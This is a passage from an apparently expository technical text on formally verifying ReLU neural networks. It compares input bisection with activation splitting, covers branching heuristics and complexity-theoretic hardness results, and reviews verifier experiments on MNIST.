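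These minimums are for the most favourable subboxes, where every cut moved the same bound. The gap shrinks most slowly when the cuts move l and u equally. It then falls below 0.4 when both are less than 0.8 in absolute value, which takes k > 0.4d. If the verifier cuts a new pixel each time, every subbox has closed by depth 314 for 784 inputs and by depth 1,229 for 3,072. Most sequences of cuts move both bounds by similar amounts, so the totals are much closer to 2^314 and 2^1229 than to the minimums. All these counts apply to input bisection with a separate relaxation for each neuron. Complexity theory provides the limits that hold for every algorithm.

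### When the growth is milder

The exponent depends on how far the unsplit bound falls short. In the running example, raising the constant 0.4 raises the true margin and the unsplit bound together. The same calculation then gives much smaller counts, assuming a new pixel for each cut:

| True margin | Unsplit bound | Subboxes, 5 inputs | Subboxes, 784 inputs | Subboxes, 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
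| 0.4 | −0.1 | 6 | 2^262 to 2^314 | 2^1025 to 2^1229 |
| 0.49 | −0.01 | 2 | 2 to 4 billion | 2^121 to 2^123 |
| 0.499 | −0.001 | 2 | 16 | 8,192 |

With a true margin of 0.499, bisection is practical on all three sizes. Above 0.5, the first bounding pass proves the property without any splits. Bisection can therefore settle an image query when the unsplit bound nearly proves the property, but the range of margins where it helps is narrow and shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

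The computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, required proving that certain functions never exceed zero on a box. According to *Sphere packings V*, a part of that proof, subdivision works very well if the function stays below some negative constant, but usually fails if the function reaches zero at some point, because the computed bound on any subbox containing that point is typically positive.

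They addressed this by checking the signs of the partial derivatives. If every derivative has a fixed sign on a subbox, the function's extreme value lies at a known corner and is easy to compute. ReluVal's monotonicity test applies the same idea to one input at a time. Since verification needs only the minimum of the margin, the verifier can fix a monotonic pixel at one end of its range. The pixel then doesn't have to be split, which would double the number of subboxes, so only the remaining pixels count towards the exponent.

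*Sphere packings V* notes that a subbox typically has to be very small before interval arithmetic can establish the sign, and bisecting an image input that finely would produce too many subboxes. In the running example, both neurons stay unstable on every open subbox, so the test fails there just as it does on the original box. On the ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal's test reduced the average depth by only about 0.5%, though this still saved 17% of the running time.

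Concentrated influence has a much larger effect. In the earlier case, 10 pixels carry half of a neuron's weight in equal shares. With that weighting in the running example, which has 784 inputs and a true margin of 0.4, each cut of one of these pixels moves l or u by 0.05, compared with 0.0013 under equal weights. The first subboxes close at depth 7 and the last at depth 9, and the proof takes 324 subboxes in total. The other 774 pixels are never cut.

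This works because the example has only one neuron to tighten. If a second neuron also needed tightening but depended on ten other pixels, the verifier might have to repeat the second set of cuts inside each of the first 324 subboxes, for a total of about 105,000 subboxes. Ten such neurons, each depending on a different ten pixels, could require about 10^25 subboxes.

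## What splitting on a neuron's activation does instead

Input bisection could need about 10^25 subboxes for ten neurons that each depend on a separate set of ten pixels. If the verifier splits on the neurons instead, ten splits determine the sign of every neuron's input and produce at most 2^10 = 1,024 parts. The exponent is the number of neurons that need a split, regardless of how many pixels each neuron depends on.

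### One split, step by step

Take an unstable neuron in the first hidden layer, with input z = w·x + b and bounds l < 0 < u. An activation split on it goes like this:

1. The verifier makes two copies of the problem. It adds the constraint w·x + b ≥ 0 to one and w·x + b < 0 to the other. Every image in the region satisfies exactly one of them.
2. It raises l to 0 in the first copy and lowers u to 0 in the second.
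3. It redraws the neuron's triangle. With l = 0, the upper side a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) becomes a ≤ z, and together with a ≥ z this leaves only a = z. With u = 0, the upper side becomes a ≤ 0, and together with a ≥ 0 this leaves only a = 0.
4. It recomputes the bounds of the other neurons as far as it can afford to, then computes a new lower bound on the margin for each copy.

The triangle's largest gap, −lu/(u − l), is now zero in both parts regardless of the number of inputs, because either l or u is zero. By comparison, in the running example with 784 inputs, halving one pixel's range only reduced the gap from 0.5 to 0.4997.

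The two parts meet along the hyperplane where the neuron's input is zero, which depends on every pixel with a non-zero weight. Lemesle and colleagues say activation splitting can handle larger inputs because a ReLU neuron often depends on many inputs, so one split acts on all of them at once. Yet the range of each pixel may stay the same. In the running example, where s is the mean of d pixels between −1 and 1, the constraint s ≥ 0 removes half of the box. But any pixel can still be −1 as long as the others make up for it, so all d pixels keep their full ranges.

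In deeper layers the cut is no longer flat. The input to a second-layer neuron is a piecewise linear function of the pixels, so the surface where it equals zero bends wherever it crosses a boundary where a first-layer neuron switches. The split still removes that neuron's triangle relaxation on both sides.

How much the split tightens other neurons' bounds depends on their weights. A neuron with the same weights and constant as the split one also becomes stable, while the bounds of a neuron that depends on entirely different pixels do not change.

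### Two parts or four in the running example

The margin in the running example is 0.4 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), and the bound before any split is −0.1. Suppose the verifier uses linear programming and splits on the subtracted neuron. Where s ≥ 0, this neuron outputs s and the relaxation keeps the added neuron's output at or above s, so the margin is at least 0.4. Where s < 0, the subtracted neuron outputs 0 and the added neuron outputs at least 0, so the margin is again at least 0.4. These two cases prove the property for any number of inputs, whereas input bisection needed at least 2^262 subboxes with 784 inputs and 2^1025 with 3,072.

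Splitting on the added neuron first works less well. It makes that neuron exact, but all of the relaxation gap came from the subtracted neuron. If the verifier keeps the old bounds of −1 and 1 for the subtracted neuron, that neuron's output can still be as high as (s + 1)/2. The lowest margin in both parts is then −0.1, at s = 0, which is no better than before the split.

The verifier can then finish the proof with two parts by recomputing the subtracted neuron's bounds under the new constraint. That neuron's input is also s, which lies between 0 and 1 in one part and between −1 and 0 in the other, so the neuron is stable in both and the bound on the margin rises to 0.4 in both. Alternatively, the verifier can split on the subtracted neuron too, which finishes the proof with at most four parts. In two of the four, the neurons have the same sign and the margin is exactly 0.4. The other two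 require s to be negative and non-negative at once, so they contain no images. (Linear programs cannot express a strict inequality, so the solver will usually reduce each of these two parts to the slice s = 0, where the margin is also 0.4.)

The recomputation has to use the constraint. An ordinary interval pass over the box would return −1 and 1 again, because no pixel's range has changed.

### Ranking the neurons

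Since splitting on the wrong neuron can be useless, verifiers need a way to choose which neuron to split. Early tools did little to guide this choice. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet had no rule for prioritising neurons, and Reluplex split on those whose constraints it had to repair most often.

The direct approach would be to compute the margin's bound for both cases of every unstable neuron, which takes up to two backward passes per neuron. Bunel and colleagues replaced it with an estimate named BaBSR, which scores all unstable neurons in a single backward pass. Let b be the neuron's own constant. Let g be the amount by which the bound on the margin falls for each unit of the neuron's output, which the verifier finds by working backwards from the margin through the relaxed later layers. The score is

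| min( ugb/(u − l), lgb/(u − l) ) − lu·max(g, 0)/(u − l) |.

The relaxed neuron multiplies the constant b by a slope of u/(u − l), which a split changes to 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The first term is the smaller of the two resulting changes in the bound. The second term is the triangle's largest gap multiplied by g. It counts only if g is positive, because the upper side of the triangle loosens the bound only where a higher output lowers the margin.

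In the running example b = 0, so only the second term matters. The subtracted neuron has g = 1 and scores 0.5, while the added neuron has g = −1 and scores 0. So BaBSR picks the subtracted neuron, whose score equals the rise in the bound from −0.1 to 0.4.

In larger networks the score is only approximate, because a split also changes the coefficients of all earlier layers and BaBSR ignores this. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing that, when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes, the two terms in the score generally dominate the improvement. They also found that splitting on the sparsest convolutional layer often did little to improve the overall bound. So if the network has a large convolutional layer with a small kernel, BaBSR does not consider that layer until all other scores are small. At that point Bunel and colleagues no longer trust the ranking, and they suggest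 alternatives such as a random choice that favours the denser layers.

The input-splitting rule from the same paper tries every input, which takes 6,144 bound computations per split on a CIFAR-10 image. BaBSR needs only one backward pass, however many neurons are unstable. Bunel and colleagues report that it works on convolutional networks where earlier methods often failed.

PyRAT's score has a similar form. It adds up the effects of fixing the neuron in each of its two states and multiplies the sum by the neuron's influence on the output. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out two possible benefits. Fixing one neuron can stabilise later ones, and the new constraint can tighten the bounds on other neurons in any layer.

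### What the constraint costs

After an activation split, the parts are no longer boxes. The formula for the minimum of a linear function A·x + c over a box does not account for the constraint w·x + b ≥ 0. If the verifier uses only this formula, its bound on the margin also covers images outside the part. The bound is still sound, but it can be looser than necessary.

Linear programming can include the constraint directly, at the price of solving a linear program for each part. The faster alternative is a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that the verifier is free to choose. It minimises

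A·x + c − β(w·x + b)

over the whole box. Within the part, w·x + b is never negative, so subtracting β times it can only lower the function, and the minimum remains a safe bound. The expression is still linear in the pixels, so the box formula applies again with the coefficients Aᵢ − βwᵢ.

In the running example, the minimum of s over the box is −1. Setting the multiplier β to 1 makes s − βs zero everywhere, so the lower bound on the second neuron rises to 0 and the neuron becomes stable.

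PyRAT uses one multiplier for each constraint and adjusts them all by gradient steps. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so it can stop at any time. Zhou and colleagues also avoid external solvers, with a method that runs on a graphics processor and uses linear constraints both to shrink the input region and to tighten the bounds of neurons throughout the network. In the running example, the constraint s ≥ 0 doesn't narrow any pixel's range, but tightening the second neuron's bounds directly would finish the proof.

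Lemesle and colleagues compared activation splitting with input bisection on the mooring-line network. With the tighter of their two relaxations, activation splitting took 2,300 bounding passes for the four properties, about half the 4,576 that bisection needed. Each pass took about a third longer, but despite this overhead the total time fell from 140 to 95 seconds. For one of the four properties, however, activation splitting needed more passes than bisection, 657 compared with 557.

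Bunel and colleagues point out that a smaller input box makes it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer, while a split on a neuron may not help the layers before it. If the verifier splits on a neuron in the third layer, a forward pass carries the new bound into the fourth layer and beyond. To tighten the bounds in the first two layers, the verifier has to propagate the constraint backwards, for example by solving two linear programs for each unstable neuron there.

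The verifier built around BaBSR does not solve linear programs for every neuron, because that is infeasible on large convolutional networks. It sets the split neuron's lower or upper bound to zero, updates the other bounds with two fast methods, and solves a linear program only for the margin. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that this can require many more parts, but say they often found the trade-off worthwhile.

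Splitting on activations can also produce empty parts, like the two in the running example, whereas both halves of a bisected box always contain images. The verifier may spend time bounding a combination of signs that no image produces, and if its bounds are too loose to rule the combination out, it may keep splitting it. Reluplex and Planet reduce this waste with conflict analysis, which identifies splits that cannot occur together so that the verifier can skip those combinations elsewhere.

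Activation splitting guarantees an answer only because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. A sigmoid, another common activation function, is curved everywhere, so cutting its input range at zero leaves a curve on each side that still needs a relaxation. Bunel and colleagues note that branch and bound works for such networks if a suitable bounding method exists. However, no finite list of activation splits removes all the error. Input bisection does not depend on the activation function having straight pieces.

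### Activation splits as cuts of the input space

An activation split sorts the images in the region into two groups, just as bisection does, and only the shape of the groups differs.

Starting from this view, Anderson and colleagues take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and cut the input region along every neuron's hyperplane, which gives up to 2ⁿ parts. Within each part, every neuron has l = 0 or u = 0, so every triangle collapses as in step 3 above. They prove that the largest error left by the linear program is then zero. The rows of the weight matrix determine the directions of the cuts, so the cuts are generally not parallel to any axis.

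Solving 2ⁿ linear programs is usually impractical, so they also ask which neuron to use for a single cut. Cutting along a neuron's hyperplane removes that neuron's term from their bound on the relaxation error in both parts, so the best cut by this measure uses the neuron with the largest term. For one hidden layer with b = 0, each term equals the neuron's BaBSR score, although the two groups derived them differently.

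The rule minimises a bound on the error rather than the error itself. Anderson and colleagues show that finding the set of first-layer neurons that gives the tightest linear-programming bound is NP-hard in multi-layer networks. Their proof reduces a known hard problem to this one, namely choosing a given number of sets whose union is as small as possible. A score that is quick to compute and always picks the best neurons is therefore unlikely to exist.

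They tested the rule on a small iris flower classifier with four inputs and three neurons, using ten test inputs and ε = 0.1. Without a cut, the linear program proved robustness for none of the ten. Cutting along the top-ranked neuron proved it for all ten, while cutting along the lowest-ranked neuron gave the same bounds as no cut.

A second experiment varied the number of inputs from 5 to 100, on random networks with 100 hidden neurons and 5 outputs. It also included a semidefinite relaxation, a slower method that constrains inputs and neurons jointly through one large matrix and usually gives much tighter bounds. For this relaxation their analysis recommends a different cut, which halves the range of a single input. The experiment thus shows how both kinds of cut fare as the input grows. The figures are the percentage by which one cut tightened the bound:

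| Inputs | Cut along a neuron, linear program (normal / uniform weights) | Cut along one input, semidefinite relaxation (normal / uniform weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.10 / 8.31 | 11.85 / 3.44 |
| 10 | 6.07 / 0.00 | 1.98 / 5.47 |
| 20 | 5.68 / 0.86 | 0.02 / 1.06 |
| 40 | 1.16 / 5.71 | 0.49 / 0.74 |
| 80 | 5.98 / 7.14 | 0.02 / 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.42 / 3.37 | 0.03 / 0.51 |

Anderson and colleagues describe the gain from the neuron cut as fairly constant at 5 to 10%, although five of the twelve values are below 5%. The gain is erratic, but it is about as large with 80 inputs as with 5. The gain from cutting one input never exceeds about 1% with 20 or more inputs. This is consistent with the 1/(2d) calculation, but it is weak evidence because each number comes from only one network, and the two cuts belong to different relaxations, one of which starts out much tighter and so may have less to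 gain.

The neuron cut helped much less in deeper networks. On networks with 5 inputs and layers of 10 neurons, a single cut in the first layer tightened the linear program's bound by 31% with one such layer, 3% with two and almost nothing with three or more. The cut removes the error from one first-layer neuron, but the errors from all later layers remain and compound. The researchers also chose the neuron partly at random in these tests, because their selection rule requires output weights that a first-layer neuron in a deep network does not have. Cutting one input under the semidefinite relaxation still tightened the bound by 5 to 11% on networks with three to six layers, which is consistent with bisection being useful when there are only five inputs. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents the approach as a form of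 branch and bound.

### Cutting the inputs along arbitrary hyperplanes

If the direction of the cut is what matters, a verifier that splits only the input space should improve when it can choose that direction. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) presents such a verifier, DCut.

Their motivating example has two inputs x and y between 0 and 1. The network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which equals max(x, y), and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Bisection cannot finish the proof because the computed upper bound stays above 1 on any subbox that contains the corner (1, 1). If x has been halved n times towards 1 and y still has its full range, the bound is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1). Halving y as well only brings it closer to 1. A single cut along the diagonal y = x solves the problem, since the output is y on one side and x on the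 other.

Bisection fails here because the true maximum is exactly 1, the same as the bound to be proved. The failure doesn't depend on dimension, and bisection would prove an upper bound of 1.1 after a few cuts. The example does show that one oblique cut can prove a property that no number of axis-parallel cuts can.

DCut picks an unstable neuron and uses the linear bounds on the neuron's input to choose the hyperplane for the cut. It then changes coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and encloses each part in a box in the new coordinates. It can then reuse an ordinary bounding pass, but the box can be larger than the part it encloses. In the example, the bound on the side y ≥ x is still 1.5 in the rotated coordinates. DCut therefore records that the neuron is active on that side and repeats the pass in the original coordinates, which lowers the bound to 1.

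Splitting on a first-layer neuron takes one cut and gives two parts. Splitting on a deeper neuron can give three, because the lower and upper linear bounds on its input generally differ. The neuron is active where the lower bound is non-negative, inactive where the upper bound is at most zero, and still undetermined in between. Because of this third part, Hjort and Rezine cannot guarantee that the procedure ends.

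Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut analysed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of the instances. In one instance of property 3, it finished with 64 verified subproblems and ReluVal with about 33,000. In one instance of property 1, the counts were 17,532 and 621,592. DCut's average split depth was lower in only 45.82% of the instances, and it was faster in only 11.58%. Hjort and Rezine attribute its slower speed to its use of linear programs.

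Some of the reduction probably comes from features of DCut other than its hyperplanes. It uses a newer relaxation, taken from ReluVal's successor Neurify, and keeps neuron bounds from earlier parts. Hjort and Rezine did not test images, which have many more inputs than the five in ACAS Xu. Finding the enclosing box means minimising and maximising each new coordinate, which would take up to 10 linear programs per part for ACAS Xu and up to 1,568 for an MNIST image.

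An oblique cut does not always close the relaxation gap. In the running example with 784 pixels, the verifier could cut along the hyperplane where the first 392 pixels have the same sum as the other 392. This cut involves every pixel, yet s can still range from −1 to 1 on both sides, because the image with all pixels at 1 and the image with all pixels at −1 both lie on the hyperplane. Both neurons therefore keep their old bounds, and the gap stays at 0.5. The cut at s = 0 closes the gap because the neuron's own weights set its direction.

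Bisection is therefore weak on images because it cuts one coordinate at a time, not because it splits the input space. For a first-layer neuron, this follows from the geometry, since the activation split that removes the neuron's error at any d is itself a cut of the input space. The argument is less complete for deep image networks, where a good cut may be a bent surface whose direction depends on the weights of several layers, and one cut is guaranteed to remove the error of only one neuron.

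## What complexity theory says about input dimension

In the running example with 784 inputs, input bisection needs at least 2^262 subboxes while activation splitting needs two parts, so the dependence on dimension comes from bisection. For other networks it comes from the problem itself, and any exact algorithm would have it. Complexity theory helps to distinguish these cases because it studies how fast the best possible algorithm could be.

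### Boxes, activation patterns and linear regions

An activation pattern labels each ReLU neuron as active (non-negative input) or inactive (negative input). The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, on which the margin is linear. A verifier could therefore answer any query by listing the linear regions and solving a linear program on each.

With n neurons there are 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but many of them may contain no input at all. How many can occur depends on d. With one input, each first-layer neuron switches at a single point, and 50 points divide a line into 51 intervals. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line. A new line crosses k earlier lines in at most k points, so it passes through at most k + 1 existing regions and cuts each of them in two. Fifty lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions. For n neurons and d inputs the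 maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) credits this formula to Zaslavsky's work of 1975 on arrangements of hyperplanes. Restricting the inputs to an L-infinity ball does not lower the maximum, because a suitable choice of weights can fit all the regions inside any such box, as *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) points out. But a neuron that is stable on the ball does not divide it, so only the unstable neurons count towards n.

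The three counts can differ enormously:

| Network | Boxes after halving every input once | Activation patterns | Linear regions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons in one layer, 5 inputs | 32 | 2^50, about 10^15 | 2,369,936 |
| 48 neurons, 784 inputs | 2^784, about 10^236 | 2^48, about 3 × 10^14 | 2^48 |

With 5 inputs, only about one in 475 million conceivable patterns can occur. With 784 inputs and 48 neurons, the dimension no longer limits the number of regions, so all 2^48 patterns may occur. The first column is not quite comparable with the others, because a linear program settles each region exactly, whereas halving every input once may leave many boxes inconclusive.

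These counts suggest bisecting the inputs when d is small compared with the number of unstable neurons, and splitting on activations when d is large. They don't help in choosing between the two methods for bigger image networks. A network with 784 inputs and 800 unstable neurons has up to 2^800 activation patterns, which is more than 2^784, but no computer could check either number of cases. Activation splitting can work on such a network only if the verifier can stop long before it has fixed every neuron.

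For the ACAS Xu networks, the worst-case number of regions can far exceed the number of subproblems a verifier has to solve. These networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each layer can divide every region left by the earlier layers into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so the whole network has at most about 2 × 10^38 regions. That is far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable activation patterns, but still too many to list. Yet Hjort and Rezine report one instance in which ReluVal finished with about 33,000 verified subproblems.

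A verifier can manage with so few parts because one bound often covers a part that contains many regions. Splitting one neuron also stabilises others, which then need no split, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes. Reluplex can often deduce from the linear constraints that a neuron has only one possible state, and according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), this greatly reduces the splitting.

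*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) found that real networks typically have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, both before and throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would help. It also showed that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only linearly with the number of neurons. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts this result with the trivial bound of 2ⁿ.

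### A lower limit on the exponent

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* whether any algorithm can do much better than listing the regions. They count the output layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers.

Their listing algorithm works through the network one layer at a time. On each region found so far, every neuron in the next layer has an input that is linear in the network's inputs, so it switches along a hyperplane. The n hyperplanes cut the region into at most about n^d pieces. After ℓ − 1 hidden layers there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and the running time is this number times a polynomial in the size of the problem. (Here n need only be the number of neurons in the widest layer.)

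The proof that this is close to the best possible relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. Trying every assignment of v variables takes about 2^v steps. Better algorithms reduce the base, but their exponent still grows in proportion to v, and the hypothesis states that no algorithm can avoid this. The hypothesis is unproven, and it is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

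Under this hypothesis, Froese and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers from two upwards, no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network has a positive output anywhere in time

f(d) · N^(o(d)).

Here N is the number of bits needed to write the problem down, f can be any function, and o(d) is any exponent that grows more slowly than d. An exponent of √d is therefore impossible, but the paper leaves open whether a running time of n^(cd) with c below 1, such as n^(d/2), is achievable. Even that improvement would leave an exponent proportional to d.

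A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where N is the network's size and the constant c doesn't depend on d. A running time of 2^d · N has this form, but N^d doesn't, because its exponent grows with d. With d = 5 and N = 1,000, 2^d · N is 32,000 steps and N^d is 10^15.

Some questions about ReLU networks do have such algorithms. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives one that decides whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial.

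Verification almost certainly has no fixed-parameter algorithm, because finding a violation is W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer. This means that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class W[1], including finding k mutually connected points in a graph, with k as the parameter. Researchers widely believe that this graph problem has no such algorithm. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on contain presumably harder problems, and finding a violation in a network with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard, because additional hidden layers let the network simulate more deeply nested logical formulas.

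### A network that searches for cliques

The proof for one hidden layer turns a graph problem into a network. Take a graph whose points come in k colours, and ask whether it contains a clique with one point of each colour, meaning k points that are all joined to each other. Froese and colleagues build a network with k inputs, one per colour, as follows:

1. They give each point its own whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of points have the same sum.
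2. For each point, three neurons produce a narrow spike of height 1 where the input for that point's colour equals its number. Further than 1/8 from the number, the spike is zero.
3. For each edge, three neurons produce a ridge of height 1 where the two relevant inputs add up to the sum of the edge's endpoints. The sum identifies the edge, because no other pair has the same one.
4. The output adds up all the spikes and ridges.

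Suppose the red points are numbered 1 and 2, the green points 4 and 8, and the blue points 13 and 21. If points 2, 4 and 13 are all joined to each other, the input (2, 4, 13) sits on three spikes and on the ridges for the sums 6, 15 and 17, so the output is 6. If the graph has no three-coloured clique, every input lacks a spike for at least one colour or a ridge for at least one colour pair, so the output never exceeds 5. Proving that 5.5 minus the output is always positive is therefore the same as proving that no such clique exists.

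The lower bound depends on the input dimension d because the number of inputs equals the size of the clique. A verifier whose running time had an exponent that grew more slowly than d could be used to find cliques faster than is possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Ordinary NP-hardness proofs let the number of inputs grow freely, so they don't establish hardness for a fixed number of inputs.

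The result also covers robustness queries, since all the inputs that matter lie in a cube, which is an L-infinity ball. Each hidden neuron in the construction reads at most two inputs, and Froese and colleagues conclude that small, sparse weights do not help even with one hidden layer. The worst case also remains when ε is smaller, because Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved in an earlier paper that verification with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard on any input region that contains a ball, however small. For a particular trained network, a smaller ε can still make the query much easier by leaving fewer neurons unstable.

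Bisection's exponential dependence on dimension is avoidable in the running example, which has only two neurons. When n is small, a verifier can go through all 2ⁿ patterns, and the input dimension d affects only the size of each linear program, so the running time grows polynomially with d. Exponential dependence on dimension is unavoidable only when the number of neurons can grow as well.

### Hardness with a single input

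Verification can be hard even when the input dimension d is small. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard with only one input if the depth is unrestricted. With one input and one hidden layer, however, n neurons split the input range into at most n + 1 intervals, which a verifier can check one by one.

Their construction packs several choices into the digits of one number. In base 10, the input 274 could stand for the choices 2, 7 and 4. The first hidden layer contains nine steep ramps, which act as steps at 100, 200 and so on up to 900. At 274 two of them are on, so their sum is 2. The network subtracts 200 and uses the next layer to extract the 7 in the same way. After k layers it has k separate numbers, and the remaining layers treat them as k inputs. (The real construction uses a base as large as the number of options for each choice.)

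Depth can thus replace dimension. By the same idea, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm runs in time N^(ℓ+d), where the exponent is the sum of the depth ℓ and the dimension d rather than their product.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found the same difficulty in models that add up several neural networks, each of which reads a single input. They proved that when the inputs are continuous, checking whether a given set of inputs is enough to fix such a model's prediction is coNP-complete. The hard part is finding the lowest and highest output of each network.

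### Whether random noise makes hard networks easy

Networks built to contain spikes at exact whole numbers look artificial. If hard cases depended on such exact alignment, a little random noise in the weights might make them easy. Something similar happens in linear programming, where the simplex method can take exponential time on specially built problems but runs in polynomial time on average after small random noise is added to their numbers.

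In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers networks chosen by an adversary, with independent Gaussian noise then added to every weight and bias. The paper proves that, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might choose. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, original coefficients between −1 and 1, and noise with standard deviation 2^(−11) (about 0.0005).

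The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas with m clauses and uses four neurons per clause. Each satisfied clause adds 1/3 to the output and each unsatisfied clause adds nothing. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't raise the maximum output, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The maximum output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy.

For the hardness result to hold under noise, the maximum outputs in the two possible cases must be far apart. Soltanalian uses a known theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum output is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others. A threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average,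 and the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). Both the margin and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to m, so the same noise level works for networks of every size.

This argument needs a gap that grows with the network. In a numerical check, Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small network. The noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the gap, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did. The theorem therefore allows many hard networks to be fragile, but not all of them.

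The four-neuron construction also limits how fast activation splitting can be. Without any noise, exact verification of these networks decides whether a formula with m clauses is satisfiable, with n = 4m. Under a standard extension of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from variables to clauses, no algorithm can verify every such network in time 2^(o(n)). No choice of neurons to split on can therefore reduce the exponent in the 2ⁿ bound by more than a constant factor.

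Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, interprets the noise result as showing that worst-case hardness remains when the parameters are randomised. The result does not show that verification is hard for typical networks. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times on trained networks and does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms for networks with a fixed number of inputs, a bounded number of unstable neurons, or large margins produced by training.

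## Experiments on MNIST

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups compared verifiers on trained MNIST networks. Activation splitting usually did better than input bisection. In most of the tests, however, the verifiers also differed in ways other than how they split, and in one test four activation-splitting methods did worse than bisection.

### ReluVal's proofs at small radii

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* includes a preliminary MNIST test of ReluVal, which splits only on inputs. The network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 98.28% accuracy. Of 1,000 random test images, ReluVal proved 956 safe at radius 1 and 721 at radius 2.

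The paper does not give the unit of the radius, but it is almost certainly one grey level on the scale from 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 1 around any image would contain every possible image, and the network would have to put them all in the same class. A radius of 1 is therefore about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale that later papers use. Even this ball contains up to 3^784 digital images, or about 10^374, since each pixel can keep its value or move one level up or down.

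The 956 images that ReluVal proved safe are weak evidence that bisection works with 784 inputs. ReluVal bisects only when its first bound is inconclusive, and the paper does not report how many images needed bisection, though probably few did. In the running example with 784 inputs, bisection was practical only when the unsplit bound nearly proved the property. In a later test on a convolutional MNIST network, a single bounding pass settled all 100 images at radius 1, although it used a tighter relaxation than ReluVal's.

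As the radius rose from 1 to 5, ReluVal timed out more often and the share of images it proved safe dropped quickly towards zero. According to the paper's introduction, however, ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 images at radius 5, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Wang and colleagues support the near-zero result in their next paper, where they write that ReluVal always times out on their MNIST networks at radius 5 and above.

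### ReluVal and Neurify on the same images

Wang and colleagues' verifier Neurify changed both the relaxation and the splitting. For an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower bound with 0 and usually the upper bound with the constant u, which loses most of the information about how the neuron's output depends on the pixels. Neurify keeps both bounds linear in the pixels, which reduces the largest error of the upper bound from u to −lu/(u − l). For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5. Neurify then splits on unstable neurons instead of inputs, starting with those that have the largest gradient bound.

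To separate the two changes, Wang and colleagues built a hybrid that uses Neurify's relaxation but still bisects the inputs. They ran the original ReluVal, the hybrid and Neurify on 100 random images at radii from 1 to 10, with a limit of 600 seconds. The three networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 24, 50 or 512 neurons each.

With the better relaxation, ReluVal settled 15% more cases on average, but this hybrid still usually timed out at large radii. Neurify verified "up to 65% more cases on average" than ReluVal. The phrase mixes a maximum with an average, and it is unclear whether the baseline is the original ReluVal or the hybrid.

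The hybrid and Neurify share a relaxation, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the split. Two other differences remain:

- **Linear programming.** After each split, Neurify calls a linear-programming solver, which takes the new constraint on the pixels into account. The hybrid bounds each subbox without a solver.
- **Counterexamples.** Neurify runs the network on the images that the solver returns, while ReluVal by default tries the midpoint of each subbox. Both proofs and counterexamples count as verified cases, so a better search for counterexamples raises the score even if it proves nothing.

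A large share of the results at the larger radii are counterexamples. In separate runs with a one-hour limit, Neurify settled 281 of 300 queries on the three networks at radius 5, 218 of them with proofs. At radius 10 it settled 222, only 76 of them with proofs.

In the same runs, activation splitting timed out more often on networks with more neurons. All three networks have 784 inputs, and Neurify ran 500 queries on each. It settled every query on the 48-neuron network, but timed out on 35 queries on the 100-neuron network and 137 on the 1,024-neuron network. This is expected if the work grows with the number of neurons that need a split, though the networks may also differ in robustness.

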